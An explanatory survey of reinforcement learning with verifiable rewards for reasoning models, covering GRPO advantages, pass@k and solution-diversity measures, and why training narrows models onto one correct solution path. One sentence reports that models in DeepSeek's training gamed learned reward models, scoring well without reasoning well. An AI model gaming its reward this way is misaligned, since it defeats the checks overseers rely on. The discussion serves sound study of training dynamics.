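# Exploration and exploitation in reasoning models trained on final-answer rewards, and the narrowing of their solutions

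## How models are trained on final answers, and how solution diversity is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers usually build one in two stages. They train a network on a very large body of text, then have it attempt problems whose answers a program can check, adjusting it so that responses like the successful ones become more likely. Researchers call the second stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and the model before that stage the base model. RLVR raises the share of problems a model gets right on the first try, often substantially. It can also concentrate the model's responses on fewer answers and fewer ways of reaching them, an effect called narrowing or diversity collapse. Researchers disagree about how much this narrowing matters and whether RLVR adds reasoning ability or only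 makes existing ability easier to sample. Both disputes depend on how the training update works and what each measure of diversity counts.

### From a language model to a reward

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can lead to different responses. In reinforcement learning, a rule like this for choosing actions is called a policy. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) describes the policy as a map from a question to a probability distribution over pairs of a reasoning text and a final answer. Training changes the probabilities of those pairs. A rollout is a complete response sampled during training.

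The checker is usually a simple program. For mathematics, the model puts its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and the program compares it with the known answer. For programming, the program runs the model's code against test cases. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. Most of the difficulty is in reading the answer reliably. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, rewrote its problems so that every answer is a whole number. For example, a problem whose answer had the form (a + √b)/c would ask for a + b + c instead.

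An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores each step of the reasoning.

For some years it was unclear whether rewarding final answers or rewarding reasoning steps would work better. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on grade-school word problems and found nearly the same rate of wrong final answers, 23.5% for a model trained on final-answer correctness and 22.3% for one trained to imitate human-written solutions. But among solutions that reached the right answer, 12.4% contained a mistaken step when the model had learned from final answers alone, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. The 12.4% figure is uncertain, ranging from 2.1% if both human raters had to flag the mistake to 22.8% if one was enough. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in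 *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps and used them to train a model that scores solutions. Choosing the best-scored of many sampled solutions solved 78.2% of a set of competition problems, well above the result with a scorer trained on final answers. They tested only how well the scorer chose among solutions, and deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote them. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning at scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), using outcome rewards and an equally weighted reward for correct formatting. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because models in training found ways to score well on them without reasoning well. It had tried process rewards early on and dropped them,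 partly, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts, because nobody could clearly define a step in general reasoning or reliably judge whether one was correct.

RLVR still commonly uses outcome rewards, according to d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a flawed argument that reaches the right answer earns 1, and two quite different correct solutions also earn 1 each.

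### One GRPO update

The usual algorithm for updating the model from these rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained a second network to predict how well a response would do and compared the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO replaces the second network with a group of rollouts for the same problem and compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of the others.

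For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model produces 8 rollouts and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The two positive advantages and the six negative ones cancel exactly. (DAPO scores wrong answers −1 rather than 0. After the subtraction and division this makes no difference to the advantages.)

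The update then raises the probability of every token in the correct rollouts and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. All tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains a blunder and later recovers from it, the update reinforces the blunder too. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and many versions add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the base model. The updated model then produces fresh rollouts, and the cycle repeats. This is called on-policy learning because the model learns only from rollouts it has just produced.

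If all 8 rollouts are wrong, or all 8 are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. This happens often on hard problems. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will produce an all-wrong group of 8 about 92% of the time. Larger groups reduce this to 85% at 16 rollouts, the number DeepSeek-R1 used, and 53% at the 64 used by DeepSeekMath. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per problem than other methods, for the related reason that an advantage is meaningful only relative to the rest of the group. In an experiment with groups of 8, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that easy problems contributed to an update on 5.26 steps per run on average, and the hardest problems on 2.14.

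Problems that the model solves on every attempt also stop affecting training. DAPO reports that the number of these problems rose throughout training, leaving fewer in each batch that had any effect. DAPO therefore keeps sampling until the batch contains only problems with both correct and incorrect answers. The AIME score rose from 42 to 50 after this step was added, the last in a series of changes.

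Dividing by the standard deviation also increases the relative weight of lopsided groups. One correct rollout among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, whereas each correct rollout in an even split gets only +1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. Dr. GRPO also removes a length adjustment that softened the penalty on long wrong answers. The division narrows the gap between lopsided and even groups but does not reverse it. With the division, the sizes of all eight advantages add up to 8 for an even split and about 5.3 for a 7–1 split; without it, the totals are 4 and 1.75. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore overstates the effect when it describes the original formula as giving a strong signal on nearly decided problems and almost none on contested ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO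 Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) generalizes the comparison: for a problem with success rate p, GRPO weights a small gain in that rate by 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01, while Dr. GRPO weights all gains equally.

### Exploration and exploitation

The standard illustration of an old difficulty in on-policy learning is a row of slot machines, the "multi-armed bandit". Suppose machine A pays out half the time and machine B 80% of the time, and a gambler who knows neither figure tries each once. One time in ten, A pays and B does not. If the gambler then always plays the machine with the better record, he will play A forever, because B's record stays at zero wins from one try and A's can never fall to zero. Playing the machine with the best record is exploitation, and playing the others to find out whether they are better, at a likely short-term cost, is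 exploration. A classical remedy adds a bonus to each machine's record and shrinks the bonus as the gambler plays that machine more.

In RLVR, each possible response is an arm of the bandit, and there are far too many to try. Song and colleagues point out that there are far fewer final answers. In their experiments on mathematics problems, a model produced fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even when many responses were sampled. They model this as a bandit with a great many arms but few outcomes, where the reward depends only on the outcome. Having few outcomes makes the search easier only if what the learner learns from one response carries over to other responses with the same answer. Otherwise, searching can be as hard as trying the arms one by one. Language models presumably meet this condition to some degree, but Song and colleagues assume this in their analysis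 and do not prove it.

Mathematics problems also differ from the casino because, while a slot machine that failed once may pay next time, a wrong answer stays wrong, and sampling it again gives no new information about that problem. It is therefore less obvious what exploration should mean here than in the bandit, and Song and colleagues distinguish two senses.

*Historical exploration* means trying more answers and methods over the course of training, to find a success that training can then reinforce. *Batch exploration* means producing varied responses at one moment, which is what someone sampling a finished model many times would want. Neither guarantees the other. A model could explore historically by giving eight copies of whichever answer it had tried least so far, then eight copies of the next, without showing any variety at a given time. It could also produce the same eight different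 wrong answers on every pass through the data, which would be varied at each step but discover nothing. These examples are constructed extremes, and in the actual training runs the two kinds of exploration tended to support each other.

### Measuring what a model can reach: pass@k

The most common measure in this literature is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each try, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since p is unknown, researchers have to estimate it from samples, and the standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Draw n responses, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

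$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of k responses, chosen from the n, that contain no correct one. With n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4, 15 of the 70 possible sets contain only wrong responses, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. Putting the observed success rate of 2/8 into the formula for known p would instead give 0.68. Chen and colleagues show that this second method is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises. A benchmark score is the average of the estimates over its problems.

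A model's score can depend heavily on the number of samples and the sampling temperature. The code model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of its problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likeliest tokens, and for one of their smaller models the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred. Comparing two models at one fixed temperature can therefore unfairly favour one of them.

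A large k makes rare successes easier to detect, but very rare ones can still be missed. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, pass@256 is about 0.92. At a success rate of 0.0001, it is about 0.025, and a 50% chance of at least one success would take about 6,900 samples. Failing a problem 256 times in a row therefore doesn't show whether the model can't solve it or solves it only very rarely. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, accept this uncertainty and define a model's practical limit as the set of problems still unsolved after k attempts, because in their experience further sampling rarely added new solutions once k was large.

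Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, since a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by unsound reasoning. Yue and colleagues took grade-school problems that a model answered correctly in under 5% of samples and read the reasoning behind the correct answers. At least one solution was sound for 24 of 25 problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with its RLVR-trained counterpart. On the harder AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing therefore inflates pass@k somewhat, but there is no sign in these small samples that it accounts for most of the score. Guessing is less of a concern for code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

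### Measuring how much the responses differ

Pass@k is only a loose measure of diversity, though it is often treated as one. It measures whether any of the k responses is correct, so a model that gives the same correct solution every time gets a perfect score.

The most direct alternative is to count distinct answers. This takes little extra computation, since the checker already extracts the answer, but the count doesn't distinguish variety from error. In a model that Song and colleagues trained with GRPO, eight samples contained an average of 2.3 distinct answers for questions the model had solved in training and 4.8 for questions it had not. Most of the extra answers on the unsolved questions are wrong. They may help exploration during training, but they are less useful to someone who wants an answer. Counting final answers also misses differences in method, since a proof by induction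 and a direct calculation that reach the same number count as one answer.

Measuring diversity among correct responses requires grouping those that count as the same solution. Each group is called a solution mode. d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a benchmark in which a program reports whether a response is correct and, if so, its mode. In the graph-colouring tasks, where neighbouring points must have different colours, each valid colouring is a mode. In the arithmetic tasks, the modes are different calculations that reach the same target.

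With modes in hand, one can count the distinct correct ones among k samples, but this number goes up whenever accuracy does. Their proposed measure takes accuracy out. Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) is the chance that two correct responses to a problem use different modes. If a fraction q_c of the correct responses falls in mode c, then

$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

It is 0 when every correct response uses one mode, and 1 − 1/m when correct responses spread evenly over m modes. To estimate it, take all pairs of correct responses and find the share that differ. Six correct responses, five in one mode and one in another, make 15 pairs, of which 5 differ, so the estimate is 1/3. Three imaginary models show how the measures come apart:

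| Model | Chance that a response is correct | Modes among correct responses | pass@8 | Expected distinct correct modes in 8 samples | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | one | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | four, equally likely | 0.996 | 2.63 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | four, equally likely | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Pass@8 hardly separates A from B. The count of modes puts C below A, although C's correct responses are far more varied than A's.

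GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is close to model A. It answered 128 of the graph-colouring problems eight times each, and all 1,024 colourings were valid, but 95.1% of the pairs of correct responses gave the same colouring.

PCMD also has limitations. It requires at least two correct responses to a problem, so it often can't be computed for the problems that are hardest for a model. Rare modes barely affect it because it squares the fractions. A mode that holds 1% of the correct responses adds about 0.02, so its disappearance would be easy to miss. The result also depends on how modes are defined, and no program can reliably separate them in ordinary mathematics, where the reasoning is free-form and there is a single correct answer. The measure also doesn't show whether an additional mode is worth having.

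Token entropy avoids the whole question of what counts as a different solution, which explains much of its popularity. At each position it measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_{t} \pi(t)\,\log \pi(t)$$

Here π(t) is the probability of token t, and H is averaged over the response. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.056. In the GRPO-trained model just mentioned, the average was 0.080 over correct responses and 0.096 over incorrect ones, which is about the entropy of a 98-to-2 split at every position. Entropy is available at every training step without extra sampling or grading, but it measures uncertainty about words. A model that splits its probability between "so" and "therefore" throughout a response but always follows the same argument can have higher entropy than one whose wording is predictable except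 at the single token that determines which of two methods it uses.

### What varied samples are good for

The simplest way to use multiple samples is majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. On the 2024 AIME, this raised the outcome-trained DeepSeek model's accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7%. Voting works when the right answer recurs and the wrong answers vary. If the responses are identical, voting returns the same answer as a single response, and if the model has settled on a wrong answer, more samples don't correct it. However, voting doesn't reward variety in itself, since a model that has narrowed onto the right answer also scores very well. In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning improved its model's majority-vote accuracy but left its pass@k unchanged.

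Search depends more heavily on variety than voting does. A program or a scoring model looks through the candidate solutions for a good one, which may be in the minority. When Lightman and colleagues let their step-by-step scorer choose from more solutions, its lead over voting grew. No scorer can choose a solution the model never generated, so pass@k, which assumes a perfect chooser, is the upper limit on how well search can do.

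Further training needs variety among the rollouts. When all the rollouts in a group reach the same answer, they get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the group adds nothing to the update. In their first GRPO runs, the DAPO developers found groups whose responses were almost identical. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful solutions, as Uesato and colleagues did in their reinforcement-learning experiments, has a similar limit, because a solution method that stops appearing in the samples also disappears from the training data.

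## Why rewarding every correct answer equally favours one solution path

An outcome reward is the same for every correct response, but in simple models of RLVR, training usually still favours one solution path (a method, or a group of responses that reach the answer in the same way). That path becomes more likely than equally good ones and can eventually displace them. The usual explanation is that the reward is no higher when the model keeps several correct paths, and the most common path receives the most updates.

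### Every mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove the first part. For a single problem, RLVR maximizes the expected reward. When the reward is 1 or 0, this equals the total probability of the correct responses, a set written here as Y⁺:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y \in Y^+} \pi(y)$$

The expected reward J depends only on the total probability that the model gives to correct solutions. A model that always gives the same correct solution has J = 1, and so does a model that spreads all its responses over a hundred correct solutions. Since J cannot exceed 1, both are optimal, as is any mixture of the two.

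The proof is short and hard to dispute, but it shows only that using one correct solution earns the same reward as using a hundred. As d'Aliberti and colleagues also note, this doesn't mean that using one is favoured. If training took probability from wrong answers and shared it among the correct paths in proportion to what they already had, the relative probabilities of those paths would stay the same. Any narrowing has to come from how training reaches the optimum.

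### How a lead grows

Lochab and colleagues describe this process as a cycle of four steps. Suppose a model follows correct path A with probability 0.30 and correct path B with probability 0.20, and answers wrongly the other half of the time. First, in a group of 16 rollouts, A appears 4.8 times on average and B 3.2 times. Second, because every correct rollout has the same advantage, A receives one and a half times as much total reinforcement as B. Third, A becomes more likely relative to B, so the next group contains relatively more of A. Fourth, B may eventually become so rare that most groups contain no example of it, and those groups give it no direct reinforcement.

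For the widening, they derive the expected change in the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B}\right] = \eta\, A^+ K\, (\pi_A - \pi_B)$$

Here η is the learning rate, K is the number of rollouts and A⁺ is the advantage that all correct rollouts share. The drift is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities, so two equally likely paths don't drift apart on average, and a larger gap widens faster.

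Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a more general version that allows any rewards. They give each outcome i its own adjustable score z_i and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

They then let the scores follow the gradient of the expected reward in infinitely small steps. Write a_i for the advantage of outcome i, meaning its reward minus the current average reward, with no division by the standard deviation. The gradient for z_i works out to p_i a_i. The factor p_i is there because the model samples outcome i with probability p_i. Since log(p_i/p_j) is just z_i − z_j,

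$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is the success rate P. When i and j are both correct, each therefore has an advantage of 1 − P, and the drift becomes (1 − P)(p_i − p_j). This has the same form as Lochab and colleagues' formula.

In the example, A's score rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 and B's at 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. If a single wrong answer accounts for all the failures, its score falls at a rate of 0.25. Taking steps of size one and recomputing the probabilities after each gives:

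| Step | Path A | Path B | Wrong answer | Ratio A : B | Next change in the log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 1.50 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.363 | 0.230 | 0.406 | 1.58 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.424 | 0.255 | 0.321 | 1.66 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.476 | 0.271 | 0.253 | 1.76 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 0.518 | 0.280 | 0.202 | 1.85 | 0.048 |

At this stage, both correct paths are becoming more likely at the expense of the wrong answer, with A growing faster than B. Someone who checked the model after four steps would see a higher success rate and two correct solutions still in use. Later, when the wrong answer has little probability left to lose, A's gains come from B, whose probability peaks a little above 0.28 and then declines towards zero.

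### How fast one path takes over

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio between outcomes diverges exponentially and that collapse is inevitable. They argue that once one outcome has a larger value of p_i a_i than the others, the log-ratio rises linearly, so the ratio rises exponentially, and the feedback then speeds this up further. Lochab and colleagues also describe the divergence as accelerating.

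Both arguments treat the advantage as fixed while the probabilities change, but with equal rewards the shared advantage is 1 − P, which falls to zero as the model learns to solve the problem. GRPO's standardized advantage also shrinks, though more slowly. For a correct rollout in a large group, it is about √((1 − P)/P), which is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 0.10 at 99%. The last column of the table shows the drift starting to fall after two steps.

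A result in Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, makes it possible to work out the speed exactly. They study the same softmax model and prove that, when two outcomes earn equal rewards, the difference between e^(−z) for one and e^(−z) for the other stays constant throughout training. Call this constant c. Then

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \frac{e^{-z_B}}{e^{-z_A}} = 1 + c\,e^{z_A}$$

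In the example, c is 1/0.20 − 1/0.30, or about 1.67, if the scores start at the logarithms of the probabilities. The ratio can therefore grow only as fast as e^(z_A), and A's score rises more and more slowly as the wrong answers disappear.

How slowly depends on something neither derivation draws attention to, the variety of the wrong answers. If one wrong answer holds the whole 0.50, training samples it constantly and pushes its score down hard, which does much of the work of raising the success rate. If the 0.50 is spread thinly over a great many wrong answers, each appears too rarely for its score to fall much. Success then has to improve through higher scores for the correct paths, and that is exactly what widens the gap between them. Solving the equations for both extremes gives:

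| Success rate | A : B with a single wrong answer | A's share of correct responses | A : B with very many wrong answers | A's share of correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 69% | 7.6 | 88% |
| 99% | 4.8 | 83% | 82 | 99% |
| 99.9% | 13 | 93% | 830 | 99.9% |

With a single wrong answer, it takes about 9 units of time to reach 90% success, 66 to reach 99% and 560 to reach 99.9%. One unit corresponds to one step in the earlier table. With very many wrong answers, it takes about 21, 120 and 1,030 units to reach the same success rates.

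The ratio grows without limit from any unequal start, so "inevitable" is right for this idealized model. "Exponential" is wrong because, in the long run, the ratio grows in proportion to the square root of time with a single wrong answer and at most in proportion to time with many. If the initial drift of 0.05 had continued unchanged, the ratio after 560 units would have been about two trillion rather than 13.

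The effect can still be harmful. When the wrong answers are varied, which seems closer to free-form reasoning, path A accounts for nearly nine in ten correct responses by the time the model solves the problem 90% of the time. In that case the drift also rises from 0.05 to about 0.09 before it fades, so Lochab and colleagues are right about the early part of training.

In this model, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the average update but not its direction. The direction is the same for any advantage that depends only on how many rollouts in the group are correct. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove this for Dr. GRPO and for another common objective, MaxRL, and the same reasoning covers GRPO. In a group of 16, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is about 0.24, so dividing by it can speed up training by a factor of about 4 at most.

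### When the rewards are not equal

A checker gives every correct response the same reward, but some methods of solution produce correct responses more often than others. If "path" means a method that sometimes leads to a wrong answer, its expected reward is its success rate, and two methods will rarely have exactly the same success rate.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every path whose expected reward is below the best loses all its probability in the limit, however popular it was at the start. Among paths tied for the best, the initially more popular one keeps gaining on the others. Dropping an inferior method is largely what training is for, unlike dropping an equally good one. Even when one method is better, its lead doesn't grow exponentially. With only two methods, whose probabilities are p_i and p_j and whose expected rewards differ by Δ, the log of the ratio of the better method's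 probability to the worse one's grows at a rate of 2p_i p_j Δ. This rate shrinks as the worse method disappears, and the ratio itself grows by at most 2Δ per unit of time.

Training can also favour a common method over a better one for a while. Suppose a model uses an excellent method (90% reliable) 5% of the time, a good one (80% reliable) 45% of the time and a poor one (20% reliable) the other half. The average reward is 0.505. Probability times advantage is 0.05 × 0.395, or about 0.02, for the excellent method and 0.45 × 0.295, or about 0.13, for the good one. The good method therefore becomes more common relative to the excellent one until the average reward gets close to 0.8 and the good method's advantage nears zero. The excellent method always recovers in the exact equations, but in a run that relies on samples it may by then be too rare for the model to produce.

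Barzdukas and colleagues also tested the unequal case in a language model with a billion parameters. They first trained it on responses beginning "I am Alice" or "I am Bob" until it chose each name about half the time. They then applied reinforcement learning on questions where Alice answered correctly and Bob refused to answer. The reward depended only on correctness, and across five runs the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. A softmax over a few whole behaviours therefore predicted at least the direction of change in a real network, although the experiment was built to resemble the theory.

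### Equal starts and arbitrary winners

If all correct paths start with the same probability, the average drift between them is zero. But a group of rollouts is a small random sample that rarely contains every path equally often. The path that happens to appear most often becomes slightly more probable than the others, and the drift then increases its lead.

Lochab and colleagues tested this in an artificial task with 20 possible outputs, of which 3 were correct. The model was nothing more than a softmax over 20 scores, so they could track every probability exactly over 300 training steps. They ran GRPO five times from each of three starting points:

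| Starting odds of the three correct outputs | Winner in five runs | Remaining entropy over correct outputs, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | the initial favourite, all five times | 16% |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | the initial favourite, all five times | 32% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | one output three times, the others once each | not given |

An entropy of 16% means that the leading output makes up roughly 96% of correct responses, and 32% means roughly 90%. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high throughout. With equal starting probabilities, the collapse took longer but still happened in every run, even though the output that came to dominate was no better than the other correct ones. The experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how quickly it would act in a language model, because the number of steps depends on the learning rate and the starting probabilities.

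One outcome can also start out more likely than another for reasons unrelated to quality. Sinha and colleagues built a small grid in which an agent could reach one destination by 35 routes and another by 7, with the same reward at both. The agent found both destinations early in training, but GRPO soon trained it to go to the first nearly 100% of the time, even with an added bonus for randomness. This happened because the first destination was easier to reach by chance and so received more updates, not because the agent never found the second. In another of their grid tasks, which had four equally rewarded regions, the agent trained with GRPO also concentrated on one.

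Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, for a bandit with any number of equally good arms and one bad arm. With a small enough learning rate and no KL penalty, a simplified GRPO ends up on a single good arm with probability 1. The same holds for REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that reinforces each sampled action in proportion to its reward. The theorem applies even when the good arms start out equally likely, because it accounts for the randomness of sampling, but it doesn't establish how quickly the policy converges. REINFORCE keeps making random changes even when every response is correct, whereas GRPO makes none after an all-correct group. Under GRPO, the updates that could favour one good arm over another therefore become rarer as the bad arm does.

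### Paths that no rollout contains

A path can also lose probability because the model doesn't sample it. A path with probability p is absent from all K rollouts with probability (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.02 and K = 16, this is 0.98¹⁶, about 72%. Lochab and colleagues place the threshold at around 1/K, here 0.0625, and argue that a path far below it gets practically no signal and cannot recover.

In the softmax model, a path that is absent from the group can still gain probability for a while. The update doesn't change its score, because the advantages in the group cancel out, so its probability changes only because other scores change. That probability always falls relative to those of the correct paths that appear in the group, but it can itself rise if wrong answers lose enough probability. Lochab and colleagues state instead that it must fall because the score is unchanged. Suppose the earlier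 example had a third correct path, so rare that it never appears. Over the first two steps, its probability would grow by about 4% and then 0.7% of its own value. Over the next two, it would shrink by 2% and then 3.5%, because the wrong answers would have little probability left to lose.

A rare path can also turn up again. At a probability of 0.02, it appears in about one group in 3.6, and each correct rollout of it then gets the same advantage as a correct rollout of the favourite. Its chance of reappearing during training depends on how many groups the training budget allows. Over eight visits to the problem with 16 rollouts each, a path that stayed at 0.02 would have a 92% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 12% for a path that stayed at 0.001. d'Aliberti and colleagues show that the expected size of the update to a path's score also shrinks in proportion to the path's probability.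 Recovery within a normal run is therefore improbable, and grows less likely the longer the decline has gone on, but it never becomes impossible.

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested larger groups as a remedy on their ModeBench tasks. Increasing the group size from 16 to 24 raised PCMD, their measure of diversity among correct responses, from 0.004 to 0.008, with no clear change in any of the five task types. Using the same number of extra rollouts to train for longer instead raised it to only 0.013. The small effect of group size fits the arithmetic above, since a path with probability 0.02 would still be missing from about 62% of groups of 24. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from much larger groups.

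### The amplification depends on the update rule

Another theoretical result seems to contradict this. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, also model GRPO as a flow over the probabilities of whole solutions, but they find that the ratio between the probabilities of any two correct solutions stays constant. On average, GRPO in their model moves probability from wrong solutions to correct ones, in proportion to the probability each correct solution already has.

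The two results differ in how they measure the size of a step. Sinha and colleagues use the ordinary gradient with respect to the scores, which changes z_i in proportion to p_i a_i. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities. This removes the factor p_i, so the score changes in proportion to a_i alone. The log-ratio then changes at a rate of r_i − r_j, which is zero when the rewards are equal.

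In the stronger claims for inevitable collapse, the natural gradient is confused with the ordinary one. Sinha and colleagues say in their abstract that the log-ratio evolves linearly in the reward difference, which is the equation for the natural gradient, not the one in their theorem. Outcomes with unequal rewards do separate exponentially under the natural gradient, but equally rewarded ones don't separate at all. Equally rewarded outcomes do separate under the ordinary gradient, but much more slowly than exponentially, so neither rule produces exponential collapse among equally good solutions. The effect also depends on the optimization algorithm, contrary to what Sinha and colleagues claim, since switching to the natural gradient removes it.

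Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar do find exponential collapse among equally correct solution paths for STaR, a method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. In their analysis, the drift equals the difference between two paths' shares of the correct responses, with no factor that shrinks as the success rate rises.

But removing the average drift doesn't protect diversity. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar point out that nothing corrects an imbalance that arises by chance, so random sampling moves the ratio up and down until a few solutions dominate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, in which a gene variant can take over a small population by luck. It finds that the typical fluctuation shrinks with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the number of rollouts per group would halve it.

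Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, reach a compatible conclusion for training with a KL penalty. They describe a selection effect, in which a correct response that was likelier under the base model has a better chance of having its probability raised at all. They also describe an effect on the size of the gain, which is proportional to the starting probability if the update has access to every correct response. They call both effects biases, but a proportional gain multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the ratios stay the same. The change in balance therefore comes from incomplete sampling in their setting too.

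### From a table of scores to a neural network

All these derivations give each outcome its own score, as if the model were a table with one entry per solution. d'Aliberti and colleagues note that their version leaves out parameters shared between solutions, the clipping rule, finite step sizes, the optimizer's behaviour, and any KL penalty or entropy bonus. The optimizer matters because much depends on the choice of gradient. Common optimizers rescale the gradient in their own way, so a real run follows neither the ordinary nor the natural gradient exactly.

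Shared parameters are the largest omission. A network generates a response token by token, using the same weights for every token. Reinforcing one algebraic solution may therefore also raise the probability of a second solution that begins with the same substitution, even if no rollout contained it. That would slow the loss of rare paths. But shared weights can also spread a preference reinforced on one problem to others.

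Carry-over between problems probably matters a great deal, because the rich-get-richer effect has few updates in which to build up on any single problem. Lochab and colleagues trained language models on 10,000 problems, going through the set twice with eight rollouts per problem each time. Each problem therefore contributed to at most two updates, compared with 300 in their artificial task. If the effect explains narrowing in such runs, it must act mainly on habits that many problems share, such as a preferred way of setting up equations.

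Two conclusions from the single-problem model need revision when a habit is shared across problems. First, the drift may continue after the model has mastered the easy problems, because correct responses still have a positive advantage on problems it doesn't yet solve reliably. Second, rewards are seldom equal, because a general method succeeds on some problems and fails on others. Some of the narrowing in a real run may therefore occur because training favours methods that work better on the training problems, which the equal-reward model doesn't describe.

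Some direct evidence suggests that likelier solutions fare better in real training. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) ranked the correct solutions sampled in GRPO runs by probability and measured how often training raised the probability of each. Low-probability solutions gained probability less often. Taking more optimization passes over each batch did not remove this bias, but it strengthened the updates enough to raise the probability of rare solutions as well. These results fit the amplification account, but they would also fit if familiar solutions were easier to reinforce for other reasons.

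## How narrowing appears during training and in tasks whose solutions can be counted

### Training compared with sampling the base model

The single-problem equations cannot show whether a model that narrows on one problem also narrows on others. Song and colleagues tested this by treating a training run as a way of sampling. If the model makes n rollouts per problem on each pass through the data, it has attempted every problem nt times after t passes. They drew the same number of attempts from the base model, then counted the problems with at least one correct attempt and the distinct final answers in each set.

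The comparison used two openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, each trained using GRPO with a KL penalty on an easy set of 7,500 competition problems and a medium set of 3,840. At first, the model in training solved more problems than the base model, because it quickly learned to solve those within its reach. Its rate of new solutions then fell faster than the base model's, and by the end it had solved fewer of the training problems than the base model had in the same number of attempts. It had also tried fewer distinct answers, even on the problems it had not yet solved.

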